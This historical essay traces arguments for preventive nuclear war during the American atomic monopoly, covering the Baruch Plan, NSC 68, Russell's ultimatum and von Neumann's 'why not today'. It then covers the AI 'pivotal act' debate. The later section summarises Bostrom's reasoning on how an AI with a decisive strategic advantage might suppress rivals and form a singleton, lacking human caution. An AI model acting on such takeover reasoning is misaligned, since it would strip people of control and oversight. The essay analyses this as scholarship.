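# Early arguments for preventive nuclear war and the AI pivotal-act debate

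## The American atomic monopoly and the decision against preventive war, 1945–1954

From July 1945 to August 1949, the period known as the atomic monopoly, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. During this period and for some years afterwards, a minority of scientists, philosophers, officers and politicians argued that Washington should use its lead to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bombs. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten war, and by several accounts the mathematician John von Neumann favoured simply attacking, but the United States did neither.

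Writers on artificial intelligence later took up the episode because they face a similar question, whether the first to hold a decisive technology may use it to stop everyone else from developing it. They call this a pivotal act, a single large action, usually imagined as using powerful AI, that prevents others from building AI that destroys humanity. Whether the nuclear case is evidence for or against such an act depends a good deal on what the United States could have done with its monopoly and why its government chose not to try.

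### Preventive war, pre-emptive attack and conditional threat

A preventive war is a war that a state starts to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, when the rival is not about to attack. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the usual modern example. A pre-emptive attack hits an enemy that the attacker believes is about to strike. Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on 5 June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, is the standard case, though historians dispute whether Egypt meant to attack. In a conditional threat of war, a state threatens to attack unless its rival accepts stated terms, hoping that the rival will give way. In October 1962 the Kennedy administration told Moscow that the United States would remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba if Moscow did not, and Moscow removed them in return for some concessions.

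Governments have reasons to blur the line between pre-emption and preventive war. George W. Bush called the Iraq invasion pre-emption while his critics called it preventive war, according to *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. A leader who expects an attack in ten years can easily come to think of the war as already inevitable. The study also discusses a useful test, which is to ask who wants the war now. Both sides may want to strike first in a pre-emptive situation, since each fears the other's attack, whereas only the side with the temporary advantage wants to in a preventive one.

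By that test, an American attack during the atomic monopoly would have been preventive. The Soviet Union had no bomb, and early post-war American studies expected it to avoid a major war for several years, according to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* by the army officer and historian Gentile (2000).

### The Baruch Plan

The United States first responded officially to the prospect of a Soviet bomb by proposing a treaty. Four months earlier, Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946) had explained in *The Absolute Weapon* why such a treaty would be hard to write. No higher authority could impose control on states, so they would have to agree to it. But a state that secretly built bombs while the others kept their word could coerce all of them, and its advantage would grow as more states complied. Inspection seemed to be the only familiar safeguard with any promise. If it were the only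 safeguard, it would have to be practically infallible, because a government that doubted it might start making bombs in secret as a precaution.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as American delegate, presented the plan that bears his name to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. It ran in a fixed order:

1. The member states would set up an international authority to own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, from the uranium mine onwards, and to license the harmless ones.
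2. The authority's inspectors would have free access to member countries, to look for secret mines and plants.
3. A state that broke the rules, say by making a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.
4. Only once this machinery worked would the United States stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them.

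Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later and proposed roughly the reverse order. He wanted states to outlaw the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and only then settle the means of control. He also refused to give up the veto.

Moscow had clear reasons to refuse. Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own bomb project, which Stalin had made a top priority in August 1945, while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period. The United States could also count on a majority in the United Nations of 1946, so without a veto, Washington and its friends could in practice impose punishment whenever they agreed on it. Free access for foreign inspectors was itself a threat to a closed police state.

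American officials later granted this last point. In early 1950 a group under Paul Nitze of the State Department drafted *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of American strategy. The group wrote that effective control would require the Soviet Union to open up so much that this would reflect, or at least begin, a change in the Soviet system. The group had also grown wary of control because an agreement on atomic weapons alone would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had a far larger army.

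At the end of December 1946 the commission endorsed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the vote produced no agreement.

### What the monopoly amounted to

That left force, but the atomic monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The official stockpile figures come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), and the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) still refers readers to that release for the years before 1962. Other published series differ. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard work of historical statistics, gives higher numbers throughout.

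| Year | Bombs, official series (U.S. Department of Energy) | Combined yield, megatons | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States had very few bombs, and even those were not ready to drop. In the spring of 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. By the official count, the country had 170 bombs in 1949, the year the monopoly ended, and had built 123 of them that year.

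Delivery was a problem too. In early 1948 the air force had only about thirty B-29 bombers fitted to carry atomic bombs, and a B-29 could not fly from the United States to the main Soviet targets and back. Pincher, the first American plan for a war with the Soviet Union, therefore relied on bases in Britain, Egypt and India, as Gentile describes. In 1947 an officer writing in an air force journal proposed one-way missions instead. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would have carried out the attack, in October 1948. Its war plan at the time designated no targets and assigned no units to specific tasks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SAC's Half Century*.

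Officials in Washington also knew too little about the Soviet bomb programme to be confident of destroying it. Planners worked partly from captured German aerial photographs and pre-war maps. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency put the most probable date of a first Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later. Officials continued to disagree about the programme after the test. In April 1950 General George Kenney, LeMay's predecessor, wrote to the air force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, that the Soviet Union might have as many as 300 bombs by mid-1952. Kenney (1950) thought the estimates of the air force's own intelligence chief were much too low, but admitted that the true figure might be far below his own. He believed that the Soviet Union was running two atomic piles (the reactors that make plutonium) and possibly two more. With the number of piles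 in dispute, the generals could not be sure that an attack would destroy them all.

American studies also found that the Red Army could easily overrun much of Western Europe. Under the Pincher war plan, American forces would withdraw from the continent, and by 1948 the planners hoped at best for a fighting retreat to the Rhine. In May 1949 a committee of officers produced the Harmon Report, which estimated the effects of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. A year earlier, the United States had not had enough bombs to attack that many. The committee expected the attacks to destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without appreciably weakening the will to fight, and thought they might even unite the population behind the government. Gentile notes that the committee added that nothing else could do serious damage quickly. That is a reason to use the bomb early in an unavoidable war,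 but a much weaker reason to start one, since the likely result was a badly damaged Soviet Union in control of Western Europe.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, according to *Tests and Test Sites*, a chapter in a history of the American nuclear weapons complex. American aircraft picked up the debris, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

### How Washington answered the calls for war

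The loudest public calls for preventive war from inside the government came after the monopoly had ended. While it lasted, officials discussed the idea mostly in secret and with some hedging. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll advised that the United States must be ready to take offensive measures "before a potential enemy can inflict significant damage upon us." The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the passage for Truman's attention and told him that the decision was political. Defense Secretary James Forrestal's covering letter described a possible law that would redefine aggression and require the president, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to forestall an atomic attack.

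Gentile treats all this as planning for preventive war, but he defines the term broadly enough to include any strike on an enemy that appears to threaten an air attack. Much of what the board and Forrestal described is closer to pre-emptive attack, so the documents probably overstate how many officials wanted war when no Soviet attack was imminent.

General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, did want a preventive war. In a report for the Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of wartime bombing, he had argued that an enemy that builds a force to destroy America has committed an overt act of war. By this reasoning, destroying that force before the enemy can use it is defence rather than preventive war.

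In the late summer of 1950, with American troops fighting in Korea, Anderson argued for preventive war to a newspaper reporter. "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week," he said. He said he needed only the order, and he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. History News Network's *Quote of the Day* (2006) reprints the passage from an analysis by the strategist Jeffrey Record. Anderson's figure of five looks more like bravado than an intelligence estimate, given what Kenney had written about Soviet piles four months before.

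Vandenberg removed Anderson from his post. TIME reported that his next assignment was to command a technical training wing in Wichita Falls, Texas, that trained aircraft mechanics and riggers. According to Gentile, Anderson's offense was that he had publicly challenged the policy of containment and frightened people. Other officers had made similar arguments in the air force's professional journal in 1947 and 1948. Just before Anderson spoke, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had called in a Boston speech for willingness to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." This was closer to a conditional threat of war than to the bombing raid Anderson had described, and the State Department disowned it at once. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing except peace.

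Nitze's group had already set out the reasoning behind the policy in April 1950. The group listed war as one of four possible courses and conceded that supporters of war had a powerful historical argument, that free countries might never mobilise in time without one. In its paper for the National Security Council, it nevertheless rejected war for three kinds of reasons.

The military reason against preventive war was that the United States could attack only with atomic weapons, which by the available estimates would not make the Kremlin surrender. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia, and the long war that followed would ruin Western Europe.

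The political reason was that after an American victory, many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that Washington had honestly tried for a settlement, and it would be hard to build a decent international order with them. Victory would also bring the United States little closer to winning the contest of ideas.

The moral reason was that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive." This is mostly a prediction about how people would feel. Nitze's group did not argue that the attack would be wrong in itself, so their moral reason overlaps with the political one.

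They wrote that these "imponderable" considerations ruled out preventive war, but not a pre-emptive attack if a Soviet blow was demonstrably on its way or about to fall. They also noted that the United States was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to force agreements on Moscow, which ruled out the conditional threat of war as well.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* says the American moral aversion to starting wars was "probably" the most important reason for the decision against preventive war. The wording of the 1950 paper gives this some support. But the military estimate also weighed against attacking, so officials in Washington never had to choose between their moral objections and a war that looked easy to win, and this evidence doesn't show how they would have chosen.

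Over the next four years, the military objection to preventive war changed from a shortage of American weapons to the prospect of Soviet retaliation. By 1954 the official stockpile stood at 1,703 weapons, ten times the figure for 1949. In a private memorandum of September 1953, President Eisenhower wondered whether an endless arms race might one day oblige the United States, for the sake of future generations, to start the war at the moment of its choosing. But in public, in *The President's News Conference* of 11 August, Eisenhower (1954) called preventive war "an impossibility today." He took the term to mean a quick police action that avoids a later catastrophe, and a war that left several cities in ruins could not be that. When a second reporter asked whether his objections were only military, he said that there were moral and political ones too, but that he saw no use in reciting them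 against something so unthinkable.

Four months later the Council's planning board wrote the ruling into a draft of basic security policy. In that draft the National Security Council (1954) ruled out preventive war by the United States or its allies, along with any act meant to provoke a war. In a bracketed passage the board gave the further reason that Soviet leaders might feel they had to strike first if they thought the United States was bent on war. The board expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years. It saw only two ways to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, an agreement that Moscow would accept or large-scale military action. It judged that starting such action was unacceptable to both the United States and its major allies, and the National Security Council repeated this judgement almost word for word in a later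 report.

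## What Russell and von Neumann argued, 1945–1950

When Nitze's group rejected a conditional threat of war in April 1950, Bertrand Russell had been publicly recommending one, on and off, for more than four years. He was a logician in his seventies with a seat in the House of Lords, and most people thought of him as a pacifist. He had opposed the First World War but supported the Second from 1940, and in 1943 he called his position "relative political pacifism", meaning that a few wars, but only a very few, are worth fighting. *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz 2000) traces these changes. Russell had favoured appeasing Hitler before 1939, later decided that this was a mistake, and did not want to repeat it with Stalin.

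### Russell's premises

In the autumn of 1947 Russell lectured in Holland and Belgium and ended with ten numbered propositions, which he thought as inescapable as a mathematical proof. Four steps do most of the work:

1. Sovereign states with atomic bombs will sooner or later fight each other, and mankind cannot long survive such wars.
2. Only a world authority with a monopoly of the most powerful weapons can prevent them. International control of atomic energy would be the first step towards one.
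3. The Soviet Union will join only under pressure.
4. The time to apply the pressure is while only one side has the bomb, because if it fails, an early war will do less damage than a late one.

In the propositions Russell wrote only of "diplomatic pressure", but his speeches leave little doubt that this included a threat of war.

The philosopher Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, finds a utilitarian calculation underneath. A small, one-sided nuclear war now is a lesser evil than a huge, two-sided one later, so if those are the only choices, we should have the small one. It helps to write this out, though Russell never did. Let p be the chance that Moscow gives in to an ultimatum, and q the chance of a two-sided nuclear war if nobody issues one. The ultimatum is the better choice if

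(1 − p) × (harm of a war now) < q × (harm of a war later).

Russell thought that without a world authority q was close to 1. If so, and if the later war is much worse, the inequality holds even when p is zero. The argument therefore supports issuing an ultimatum even if Moscow is certain to refuse it, which is hardly different from supporting war. Russell often said that he expected the Russians to give way, which made his proposal easier to accept, but his argument doesn't depend on that expectation.

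George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containment, also gave a reason to doubt the third step. He warned in 1947 that threats could put the Kremlin in a position where it felt unable to yield, even if yielding was common sense. If he was right, the ultimatum itself would have lowered p. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, is otherwise sympathetic to Russell but finds no sign that he knew Kennan's argument, and counts this as a weakness.

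### What Russell proposed, year by year

Russell's estimate of p fell over these years, and much of the quarrel about him comes from quoting one year's statement as if it stood for all of them. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three policies that people have attributed to him:

- **War without conditions.** The West should attack.
- **A threat expected to succeed.** The West should attack unless Moscow accepts international control, and Moscow will probably accept.
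- **A threat expected to fail.** The West should attack unless Moscow accepts, and Moscow will probably refuse.

Russell began his first article on the bomb on 9 August 1945 and heard about Nagasaki while he was writing it. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Russell (1945) dismissed a voluntary pooling of weapons as Utopian. He described a "less Utopian and less desirable" course, in which America would use its temporary superiority to disarm every country except itself and its close allies. He thought one or two wars might be necessary but would be brief. He feared that Washington had too much respect for international justice to try it.

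On 1 September, two weeks after the article came out, Russell wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and used the bomb to establish a world empire. This would read as a call for war without conditions, but Russell called it "a thing which I should not dream of advocating" and added that it would not happen. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an American Heritage review of William Poundstone's book on von Neumann and game theory, replaces the disclaimer with an ellipsis, which makes a gloomy private remark look like a policy. Still, the disclaimer is odd, given that Russell had just published a milder version of the same plan.

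Russell set out a full ultimatum in "Humanity's Last Chance", in the British magazine *Cavalcade* of 20 October 1945. He wanted a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it still refused after time for reflection, the conditions for a justifiable war would be met, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find." Perkins points out that Russell did list these conditions, contrary to Lackey's complaint: peaceful persuasion has failed, the war can be won without complete exhaustion, the world government is democratic, and the aim is a system that makes wars less likely.

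Russell did not say in the article how likely the Soviets were to agree. Perkins still classes it as a threat that Russell expected to succeed, because Russell sounded moderately hopeful elsewhere that autumn. In November, Russell told the House of Lords that the Soviet government would see the case for international control if someone put it convincingly.

Russell later said he had favoured threats because Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan. But Baruch presented the plan eight months after the *Cavalcade* article, so the Soviet refusal may have hardened Russell's view but cannot have caused it.

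By the summer of 1946, in "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", Russell was arguing mainly from the experience of the 1930s. He wrote that appeasement encourages ever greater demands until one becomes intolerable and war follows anyway. This is an argument for firmness in general, and it supports an ultimatum only if Stalin resembled Hitler in the relevant way, as Russell believed he did.

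The clearest example of a threat expected to succeed is Russell's speech to the Royal Empire Society in London on 3 December 1947. He imagined an alliance so strong that it could invite Russia to join on its terms and add, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you." He was "inclined to think" that Russia would acquiesce. Nine days earlier, though, he had written to Albert Einstein that the only hope of peace, a slender one, lay in frightening Russia. So even in 1947 he was more hopeful in public than in private, which makes Perkins's second category a little too simple.

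In February 1948 the Communists took power in Czechoslovakia. In March Russell again recommended the threat but offered "no opinion" on whether the Soviets would comply. In an April essay he ranked the possible futures. His first choice was a peaceful division of the world into two blocs, which he thought unlikely, and his second was an early war ending in American victory. He recommended building up Western strength to deter Moscow and included no ultimatum, though he still expected a war.

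On 5 May 1948, a few weeks after Soviet forces had begun to interfere with traffic into Berlin, Russell wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California. He told Marseille that communism must be wiped out and world government established, and wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He said he hoped he was wrong. Perkins classes this letter, and nothing else Russell wrote, as a threat expected to fail. The letter also shows that Russell thought a war would be worthwhile even though it would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", although in public he had been promising a war short enough to avoid utter ruin.

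The talk that most damaged Russell's reputation took place at Westminster School in London on 20 November 1948. His main advice was to strengthen the Western alliance until the Russians saw that they could not make war successfully. When someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, Russell answered that there were three alternatives if Russia's aggressive policy continued: war before Russia had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable, and the choice between the other two seemed clear to him.

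Newspapers reported a call for immediate war. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, remembered Russell's answer decades later as an argument for a nuclear strike. The answer doesn't fit any of Perkins's three policies well, because Russell was comparing wars and had attached a condition. But he also expected the condition to hold, as Lawson pointed out, and a listener who accepted both the comparison and the forecast would naturally conclude that the West should attack soon. When another member of the audience asked Russell how he knew that the war would be short, he replied that some people who knew had told him so.

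Russell repeated the threat of war in an article of 3 September 1949, five days after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. He argued that the West should insist on international control while it could, "even to the point of war, if necessary."

### Was the ultimatum a call for war?

Lackey thinks the difference between Russell's ultimatum and a plain call for war "virtually dissolves", because Russell was asking the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty, and no government accepts such terms. Perkins replies that Russell asked for much less. Moscow would have lost the right to make war and to arm itself as it liked, but it could have kept socialism and its own form of government, which would have been much better than losing a nuclear war.

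Perkins is right about the terms as written. But Nitze's group later judged that effective inspection would require, or at least begin, a change in the Soviet system. Stalin had good reason to see the demand the same way, so Lackey's description is probably closer to how Moscow would have understood the ultimatum.

The two philosophers also disagree about whether it matters that Russell expected the threat to succeed. In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, Lackey (1996) compares two killers, each resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. One thinks the chance of meeting her is five percent, the other ten. Lackey argues that they are equally wicked because each has resolved on the same act. If probabilities matter at all, he argues, the actual ones matter rather than the ones Russell believed, and Russell had very little information about how Moscow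 would react. Lackey adds that Stalin would have believed the threat only if Washington had publicly and irrevocably committed itself to attack, so the threat would have been either an ineffective bluff or a murderous commitment.

Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, answers with a standard utilitarian distinction between whether an act is right and whether the person who does it deserves blame. Someone who sincerely believes that a threat will prevent war is less blameworthy than someone who expects it to cause one. That seems correct as a judgement of Russell, and it makes the difference between his speech of December 1947 and his letter of May 1948 important in deciding how much blame he deserves. But it does little to justify the policy, because a government deciding whether to send the ultimatum would have needed to know the actual chance of war, and Russell's sincerity was no evidence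 about that.

Blitz defends Russell more fully, arguing that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war, only a conditional threat meant to avoid it. He compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a suspect to confess, and who is not pleading for an execution as a prosecutor who asks the court for that penalty would be. Blitz also argues that the odds of Soviet compliance are secondary, because Russell consistently preferred outcomes without war, even when he thought them unlikely.

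Perkins objected that Blitz's wording suggested Russell wanted only to threaten Moscow, when Russell wanted the West to fight if Moscow refused. In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz changed his wording to a threat "to wage war", but argued that a government should decide again before it attacks, since circumstances may have changed. This is sensible advice, but it isn't what Russell told the Royal Empire Society, and a Soviet leader who knew the West would decide again would have had less reason to give in to the threat. "Conditional threat of war" is a fair name for Russell's proposal as long as it includes carrying out the threat.

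### Einstein's alternative

Einstein accepted Russell's first two premises but rejected the third. In a November 1947 article, he proposed inviting the Soviet Union into a world government with the power to provide security. If the Soviets refused, he argued, the other countries should form the government without them and design it so that they could join later.

That month Einstein also sent Russell comments on one of Russell's articles, which Einstein's committee of atomic scientists was willing to reprint if Russell changed it. According to Blitz's reconstruction of the exchange, Einstein thought the Baruch Plan was sensible but that the order of its steps unduly favoured the United States. He objected to Russell's suggestion that the Soviet Union was waiting until it could win an atomic war, because he thought printing it would increase the danger of a preventive war. He also suggested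 appealing to Russia's self-interest instead of applying the "pressure" Russell wanted.

Russell refused the changes. He replied that any attempt to conciliate Russia was useless, and that he had thought so since his visit there in 1920. He denied having said that Moscow was preparing an aggressive war. He said that it expected to have to fight a defensive one, and that it would act the same way in either case.

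Blitz sides with Russell on strategy. He argues that states had accepted international organisations only after great wars, and that an authority that put off the Soviet problem would not have persuaded them to give up much sovereignty. A simpler objection is that the authority Einstein proposed could not have stopped a Soviet bomb, so it would have left the two-sided arms race that he and Russell both feared. Its great advantage was that it did not require anyone to start a war. The proposal looks better the less certain one is that an arms race must end in war, and Russell himself was less certain by the early 1950s, when he put the chance of war at six to four.

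He had also described something similar in 1945. Towards the end of the *Cavalcade* article, he admitted that his confederation was probably Utopian. As a fallback, he suggested that America keep its bombs and protect any country that joined its alliance and made no bombs of its own. He thought this would probably secure peace with far less harm than another war. Perkins thinks this anticipated NATO. The passage weakens Russell's later claim that the only choices were an early war, a late war and submission.

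### Denials and an admission

Eight days after the Westminster School talk, Russell wrote to *The Observer* that he had not urged immediate war and had said only that the democracies should be ready to use force and make this clear to Russia. In his 1950 Nobel lecture he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In April 1951 he admitted in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped to persuade the Russians with threats. In October 1953, in *The Nation*, he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention".

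Marseille published the 1948 letter a year later. In 1959, John Freeman asked Russell on BBC television whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, and Russell answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He said he had not advocated a nuclear war but had wanted great pressure on Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan. He had thought war might be necessary if Moscow kept refusing, though it would probably give way. He had been prepared to fight, since "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." He explained his earlier denials by saying that he had completely forgotten his old view, and he repeated this explanation in his autobiography.

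His biographer Ronald Clark thought that Russell was trying to hide a warlike period. Perkins defends Russell's denials up to 1953 as true, because Russell was denying only that he had called for war without conditions. Perkins finds the later confession harder to explain. Russell can't have completely forgotten in 1953 what he had admitted in print in 1951. In the autobiography he also described the Marseille letter as a threat that he had thought very likely to work, although he had told Marseille the opposite. Perkins suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the movement against nuclear weapons, preferred to confess to the milder position. Blitz thinks that Russell, annoyed by repeated questions, came to confuse two positions that no longer differed in practice once both sides had the hydrogen bomb. Either explanation could account for the confusion, but the error about the Marseille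 letter was convenient for Russell.

### Von Neumann and "why not today?"

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped design the atomic bomb and founded game theory, offered no terms by which Moscow could avoid an attack. In a widely quoted remark, he said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" He added that if the attack were proposed for five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

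The earliest known printing of the quotation is in an obituary in *Life* magazine of 25 February 1957, *Passing of a Great Mind*. Blair (1957) writes there that von Neumann "was remarking" this in 1950, but does not say where or to whom. Later authors copied the quotation from one another, and Blitz traces it from Poundstone's book through an earlier biography to Blair. The American Heritage reviewer states that *Life* quoted von Neumann in 1950, apparently confusing the date of the remark with the date of the magazine. The quotation may well be accurate, but a journalist reported it seven years after the remark, when von Neumann was no longer alive to confirm or correct it.

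Blair's obituary of von Neumann is better evidence for his general view than for his exact words. According to Blair, von Neumann urged the United States right after the Second World War to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any. He reasoned that the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently, and that world government was inevitable but could never come about while Soviet Communism dominated half the globe. Blair also quotes him as saying that with the Russians it was "not a question of whether but when." The reasons Blair gives are political and close to Russell's first two premises, although popular accounts often link von Neumann's position to game theory.

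Von Neumann differed from Russell over what Moscow could do to avoid the attack. Russell's ultimatum offered it peace in return for international control, while von Neumann, as Blair reports him, offered no terms. Poundstone sees only a difference of degree between the two men, while Blitz sees a difference in kind. Blitz is right about most of Russell's public statements, since a Soviet government that accepted the terms would have been safe. Russell came much closer to von Neumann, however, in the letter to Marseille, where he kept the ultimatum but no longer expected it to work. By 1950 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, so attacking "today," as von Neumann urged, could no longer have preserved the American monopoly. At best it would have destroyed a small Soviet arsenal before it grew.

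The physicist Leo Szilard did not support a first strike, though some writers also name him as a supporter. Their mistake seems to rest on individual recollections and on a 1944 letter to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. Szilard wrote there that two powers could not both have the bomb and remain at peace without an indissoluble political union, and that it would therefore be imperative to control all deposits of the raw material, "if necessary by force." He did not propose an attack on the Soviet Union, then an American ally. In 1945 he led the scientists who opposed dropping the bomb on Japan, and in a 1947 open letter to Stalin he wrote that the Russian people wanted peace, just as the Americans did.

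## The unused monopoly as a lesson for AI, 2014–2021

In 2014 two writers on artificial intelligence drew different lessons from the American atomic monopoly. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked whether a machine in the same position would hold back as the United States had. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2014), in *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, took the episode as evidence that governments will not deal with dangerous AI in time. Readers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, then argued over whether the United States could have used its lead and whether it should have.

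### Why an AI might not hold back

In his fifth chapter, Bostrom asks whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. He calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". A project with that advantage might suppress its competitors and form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a world democracy, or a strong set of global norms with effective enforcement, provided it could solve all major global coordination problems.

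The lead need not be long. Bostrom puts the gap between the two superpowers at between one and 60 months for six Cold War technologies, including 49 months for the fission bomb. He then imagines that AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, and that one project starts six months ahead of its rival. The system takes nine months to start contributing more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence, its rival is still three months short of the nine-month mark. Six months is a decisive lead in this example because most of the progress comes at the end.

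Bostrom considers whether the winner would use its lead to form a singleton, and offers the United States of 1945 to 1949 as a "vaguely analogous" case. He says only that the country may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. It could have built up its arsenal as fast as possible and then threatened, and if necessary carried out, a first strike on the industry behind any nuclear programme, in the Soviet Union or anywhere else. He names Russell and von Neumann as advocates of launching or threatening such a strike, a description broad enough to cover both men's positions. Alternatively, the United States could have used its bombs as a bargaining chip to get a United Nations that had no veto and held a nuclear monopoly. He treats the Baruch Plan as a version of this more benign course.

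The benign course has also had supporters in AI governance. One member of an online reading group on the book suggested a framework, partly modelled on the Baruch Plan, that would start with rules for military drones and expand from there. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the Baruch Plan at length for lessons about later technologies.

Bostrom lists several things that might stop a human organisation from turning a decisive advantage into a singleton, and doubts that they would stop an AI. One is risk aversion. Few people would stake all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and few states would risk all their territory for a ten percent chance of ten times as much. Both bets leave the expected amount unchanged, so an agent that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would be indifferent to them, and would accept either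 if the odds improved even slightly. People also follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, or settle for an outcome that is good enough. And they are wary of drastic, irreversible steps because they know that revolutions often disappoint the revolutionaries, whereas a superintelligence might see more clearly how things would turn out.

Another obstacle is internal coordination. Suppose sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and disenfranchise the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the other fifteen. Everyone in the original hundred therefore has reason to fear being excluded eventually, and so to uphold the existing rules. An AI that is a single unified agent doesn't face this obstacle because it has no internal factions.

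Finally, Bostrom writes that even during the monopoly, the moral, economic, political and human costs of conquering the world by nuclear war would have been "almost unthinkably large". He contrasts this with a country so advanced that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm. If that country meant to benefit everyone, for instance by setting up a fair world government, he isn't sure there would be a cogent moral objection.

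Unlike the others, this last point would apply equally to a human government that controlled a very powerful AI. Such a government would still have its factions and fear of losing everything, but it would have to sacrifice much less to act. The other points depend on what the AI wants and how it decides. Bostrom says that an AI *need not* share human caution, not that it won't.

He also doesn't try to show which of these considerations influenced Washington. Later retellings are less careful. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine summary of the chapter, concludes that "quintessentially human considerations" prevented the United States from exploiting its advantage. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two security researchers attribute the restraint to ethical, political and normative constraints. But Nitze's group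 also had military objections, and none of their reasons resembles Bostrom's problem of internal coordination. So the case is at best weak evidence that human scruples restrain a power that is sure of winning, or that an AI without them would behave differently.

Some readers doubted that the advantage had been decisive. *Superintelligence 7*, by the researcher Katja Grace (2014), summarised the chapter for the reading group, and one participant proposed that the United States could have hit Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would more likely have prompted it to take the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if a country with a large share of the world's resources could have taken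 this route, a small group would have found it hard to do so.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the same point about AI in a dissent he contributed to Grace's summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group does further research more slowly than the rest of the world and gains more by selling what it has. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, a jump he thought conceivable but unlikely.

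### Gwern's parable

Gwern sets his story seventy years in the future, in a Western country called Nacirema. A government project produces a revolutionary technology, and officials hurriedly use a prototype abroad, where it kills hundreds of thousands of people. Experts expect a despotic rival in the East to need a decade or more to copy it. A world-famous genius who helped design the project's computers proposes giving the rival an ultimatum to accept inspection or be destroyed. The politicians do nothing useful, since the plan has no political backing and the public is tired of war, and the rival catches up in half the expected time. At the end Gwern admits that he meant seventy years *ago*. The technology is nuclear fission, Nacirema is America, and the genius is von Neumann.

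In the discussion that followed, Gwern argued that governments that had mishandled nuclear weapons would also mishandle AI, because nuclear weapons were the easier problem. The physics was settled, the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons did, and governments had years in which to act. He expected AI to be harder to understand, more useful in civilian life and less likely to come with a clear warning. His argument was meant for the case where AI improves over years. If the whole transition took days, politicians' competence would matter little.

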